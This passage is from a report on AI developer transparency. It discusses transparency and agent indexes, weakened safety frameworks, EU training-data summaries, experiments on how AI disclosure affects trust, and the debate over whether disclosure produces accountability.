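The average was 40.69, but the top three companies account for much of it. The other ten averaged about 30.

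Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for information on how people use their models and 26% for information on computing power. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it published, so customers can't tell whether a high-scoring model was trained on the answers.

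Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on their models' abilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published those results at release. One likely reason, according to Wan and colleagues, is that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

IBM earned every point for information about what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score shows that this kind of disclosure is possible, although IBM may have had less to lose from it than a leading developer would. It estimated that an 8-billion-parameter model in its Granite 3 family cost about $10 million in total, so rivals probably had less to gain from its secrets. Developers that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose much else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights, and their scores averaged about 30.

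The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in the latest edition, partly because the index changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged. The researchers also tightened indicators that had rewarded vague answers and added four companies, all of which scored below average.

The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The seven that submitted reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six, partly because a company can disclose information in its own report that no outsider could find.

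But some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped saying how much training data it had used. Several large developers probably became less open, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, such as who is responsible for it, what it can do without approval and how its developer tested it. They didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

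The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and 135 of those 227 were among the 240 fields on safety. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Anthropic had published something on all eight safety fields for Claude Code, while Moonshot AI and Manus had each covered only one.

Only four agents had system cards separate from any card for the underlying model. The OECD found a similar gap in the latest HAIP reports, where few organisations described assessing the whole system.

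Staufer and colleagues also found no documentation that 21 of the agents tell people by default that they are AI. They finished before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026, so that number may since have fallen. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already reported that developers shared plenty of information about agents' abilities but little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for including agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

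An empty field may mean that the developer skipped the test, or that it ran the test and kept the results private. Either way, the effect is much the same for a customer choosing between two agents.

### Whether developers keep promises and obey disclosure laws

In 2023, a group of AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that 11 companies, including IBM and Meta, scored 0% on that commitment. Wan and colleagues explain that these 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The companies may still have protected their weights well, but the White House had set up no way to check and had worded many of the commitments vaguely.

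Safety frameworks are more specific, but companies can change them. Both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require developers to explain changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time, to test how much a reader would learn from such explanations. In eight of the comparisons, the developer had published a changelog or an announcement. These documents failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. That figure includes changes that the developer mentioned only in general terms, such as "we revised our safeguard requirements". Without them, the share is 30%.

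Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers did not identify 70% of the changes in this group, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind removed a doubling in speed as an example from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

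Zhu doesn't claim that developers hid these changes on purpose. Staff who write a changelog may think more about what they have added. An important weakness of the study is that Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%.

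EU law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, the subject on which companies scored worst in the transparency index. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for these summaries in January 2026, five months after the requirement took effect, and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

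The EU could not impose fines until 2 August. By that week, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80, and another 46 models apparently lacked a summary. The approach of enforcement probably explains much of the increase, although companies also released more models and the lab kept searching.

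The lab gave most large developers' summaries poor grades. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, did best. In August, the lab reported that no company had listed the websites it collected data from. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. A newspaper therefore can't tell whether its articles were in the data.

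A high score for voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee compliance, either. IBM had the highest score in the transparency index, but the lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's newer Granite models. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

### Equal scores and unequal usefulness

In an invented example, a researcher asks two developers the same five questions and gives a point for each answer. A bank is deciding which developer's model to use for reading loan applications.

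| Question | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What mistakes does the model make? | "It can make mistakes, so check important information" | It misreads 3% of figures in scanned bank statements |
| How did you test it? | "Extensively, before release" | On 2,000 statements from 40 banks |
| How do you announce changes? | On a website | By email, 30 days ahead, with new test results |
| How much energy did training use? | A precise figure | No answer |
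| Which uses do you advise against? | No answer | Reading handwritten documents |
| **Score** | **4** | **4** |

If the bank receives 10,000 applications a year with six figures in each, it can use Developer B's answer to estimate that about 1,800 figures will be misread. It can then decide to show applicants the figures and ask for confirmation, a decision for which Developer A's answer provides no basis. A researcher studying the environmental effects of AI would prefer Developer A, so a single score can't show how useful a disclosure is to every reader.

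Wan and colleagues tried to stop answers like Developer A's from earning points. In earlier editions, a company could get credit for describing a language model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Blankvoort and colleagues went further by grading usefulness separately, and found a real case of the same problem. The summaries for Bielik, a Polish language model, and Bria 3.2 both received a B+ for transparency (88% and 87%), but Bielik's scored 71% for usefulness and Bria's scored 95%. Bielik's developer had sent readers to outside papers for details of its public data sources, while Bria's developer had used only licensed data and so had less to explain. However, the researchers judged usefulness themselves and did not watch a copyright holder try to use either summary.

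None of these scores measures whether an answer is true. Developer B's 3% would earn the same point even if the developer had tested only clean, well-printed statements. In the transparency index, a company can also earn some points by saying it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. That is honest and sometimes helpful, but the public still doesn't get the information.

Companies can also learn how to answer. Wan and colleagues gave them sample disclosures, and IBM copied the samples' format in almost every answer, so its 95 points reflect careful preparation as well as openness.

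### What happens when people learn that AI was involved

Most experiments on disclosing the use of AI found that disclosure reduced trust, although the OECD hopes that transparency will increase it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. They attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people considered the work less proper. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews this research and cites similar results for news and mixed ones for advertising. All the participants were American, Dutch or British.

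Labelling the source can change how people judge the same content. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment in which students preferred correct answers from ChatGPT when they didn't know the source, but favoured human experts when the answers were labelled. In another experiment, people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, but by a smaller margin once they knew which were which. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust less among people who already thought well of AI.

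*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared one-line and detailed notices about the use of AI in news articles. Only the detailed notices lowered readers' trust, as measured by a questionnaire and by whether readers subscribed. Yet readers said they preferred detailed notices, or short ones they could expand. A publisher that wanted only to keep readers' trust would therefore choose the one-line notice, even though readers want more information.

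Disclosure can also reassure people who already suspect that AI was involved. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about who had written research abstracts that carried no disclosure notice. A notice ended the speculation and made readers trust the abstracts more, although they still gave the lowest ratings to those written entirely by AI. This effect may become more common as more people come to expect AI everywhere.

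Even when an AI system deserves less trust, a bare label doesn't help people tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and a label makes a user reject one answer in five at random. On average, she avoids two mistakes and loses 18 correct answers. If she also learned from the label that most of the errors concerned tax, she could check the tax answers and accept the rest.

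These experiments mostly concern people who used AI as a tool for writing or similar work, so they provide little evidence about a loan applicant, who can't easily apply elsewhere. They do suggest why voluntary disclosure is hard to sustain, since a writer who admits to using AI may lose readers to one who uses it and says nothing. Requiring everyone to disclose puts the honest writer at less of a disadvantage.

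### Whether published reports change anyone's conduct

There is fair evidence that outside measurement makes developers publish more. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both have cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

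Such gains can be temporary, as Meta's and Mistral's later scores show. Feedback also doesn't always lead to a better document. Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four developers whose summaries they had identified to discuss the results, and only the team behind Apertus, the Swiss model, replied. The team promised to deal with the problems in its next summary, but the lab later gave the summary for Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

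It is much harder to show that publication makes a developer's products safer. OpenAI corrected the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio had reported it privately before release, so the fix doesn't show that publication helped. The internal benefits of preparing a HAIP report were reported by the companies themselves.

The evidence about buyers is indirect. The four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. That is plausible, but the sample is only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. The comparison also doesn't show that any customer changed supplier because of what a company disclosed.

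Regulators and legislators seem to use published information. Wan and colleagues say the first edition of the index influenced the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. The AI Accountability Lab cites press reports that the AI Office is investigating the missing and inadequate training summaries. The British committee chair was able to question Anthropic about redactions only because METR had published a report in which they were visible.

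### When disclosure works

Governments required disclosure in many fields before AI. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied a range of these policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that they work best when the information fits into decisions people already make. Readers have to understand the information and be able to act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it has to notice what they do and have a reason to respond.

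Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are their best-known example. Diners can understand the letter in the window at once and eat elsewhere if the grade is poor, which gives owners a reason to clean their kitchens. Later researchers have disputed how much these grades reduced food poisoning, so even a well-designed policy may achieve less than it first appears to.

The same conditions suggest which disclosures about AI are likely to work.

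| Disclosure | Can the reader understand it? | Can the reader act on it? | Will the organisation notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a chatbot is AI | Yes | Only if there is an alternative, such as a human adviser | Only if many people leave or complain |
| A model's known errors, given to a bank before it buys | Yes, with help from its engineers | Yes, by testing the model or choosing another | Yes, through lost sales |
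| Specific reasons for refusing a loan | Yes | Yes, by correcting a mistake | Yes, through requests for review |
| Summary of training data | Often too vague at present | A copyright holder could object or sue | Yes, if it does |
| System card of 200 pages | Mostly specialists | Regulators, journalists and business customers can | Yes, if they respond |

The bank is in the best position of these readers because it has experts, a choice of suppliers and enough money at stake to read the documents. Members of the public rarely have any of these, so they depend on others to read long public reports for them. An AI company that wants the public to benefit from its system card should therefore make the card easy for journalists and researchers to compare with earlier ones.

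### Whether transparency replaces accountability

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is the best-known criticism of relying on transparency. They argue that people who can see into a system don't necessarily understand it, and that understanding it doesn't give them the power to change it. A company can therefore publish a great deal without changing what it does, leave the public to work out what the information means, and answer complaints by pointing out that it disclosed everything.

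The studies of what developers publish give this criticism some support. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 15 had developers who referred to a general safety framework, but outsiders could find no safety results for most of the 30. Staufer and colleagues compare this to a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish principles but choose which evidence to release. Zhu's results are more troubling, because a framework can reassure customers and legislators for years while its commitments weaken.

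The criticism is strongest where the people reading a disclosure have no power to act on it. An applicant with no right to a review gains little from learning how the bank scored her, however detailed the explanation, because she needs someone with the authority to change the decision. For the same reason, the White House commitments would have achieved more if an official had been responsible for checking that the companies kept them, even if the companies had published nothing more.

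Holding developers accountable still requires some disclosure. A regulator can't investigate a broken promise if it doesn't know what the company promised, and a court can't assess a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Zhu could measure the weakening of safety frameworks only because developers had published them, and in several cases only because the Internet Archive had kept old copies. The AI Accountability Lab could identify missing summaries because a law required them.

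Ananny and Crawford are right that disclosure alone doesn't enforce commitments, but enforcers also need information to act on. Zhu proposes a modest rule that would help: developers should list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of this requirement. The one Anthropic published for a 2026 revision showed all five material changes, including two that the company's written summaries had not fully identified. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from companies that signed the safety chapter of the code, so it could make the same comparison now, without a new law.
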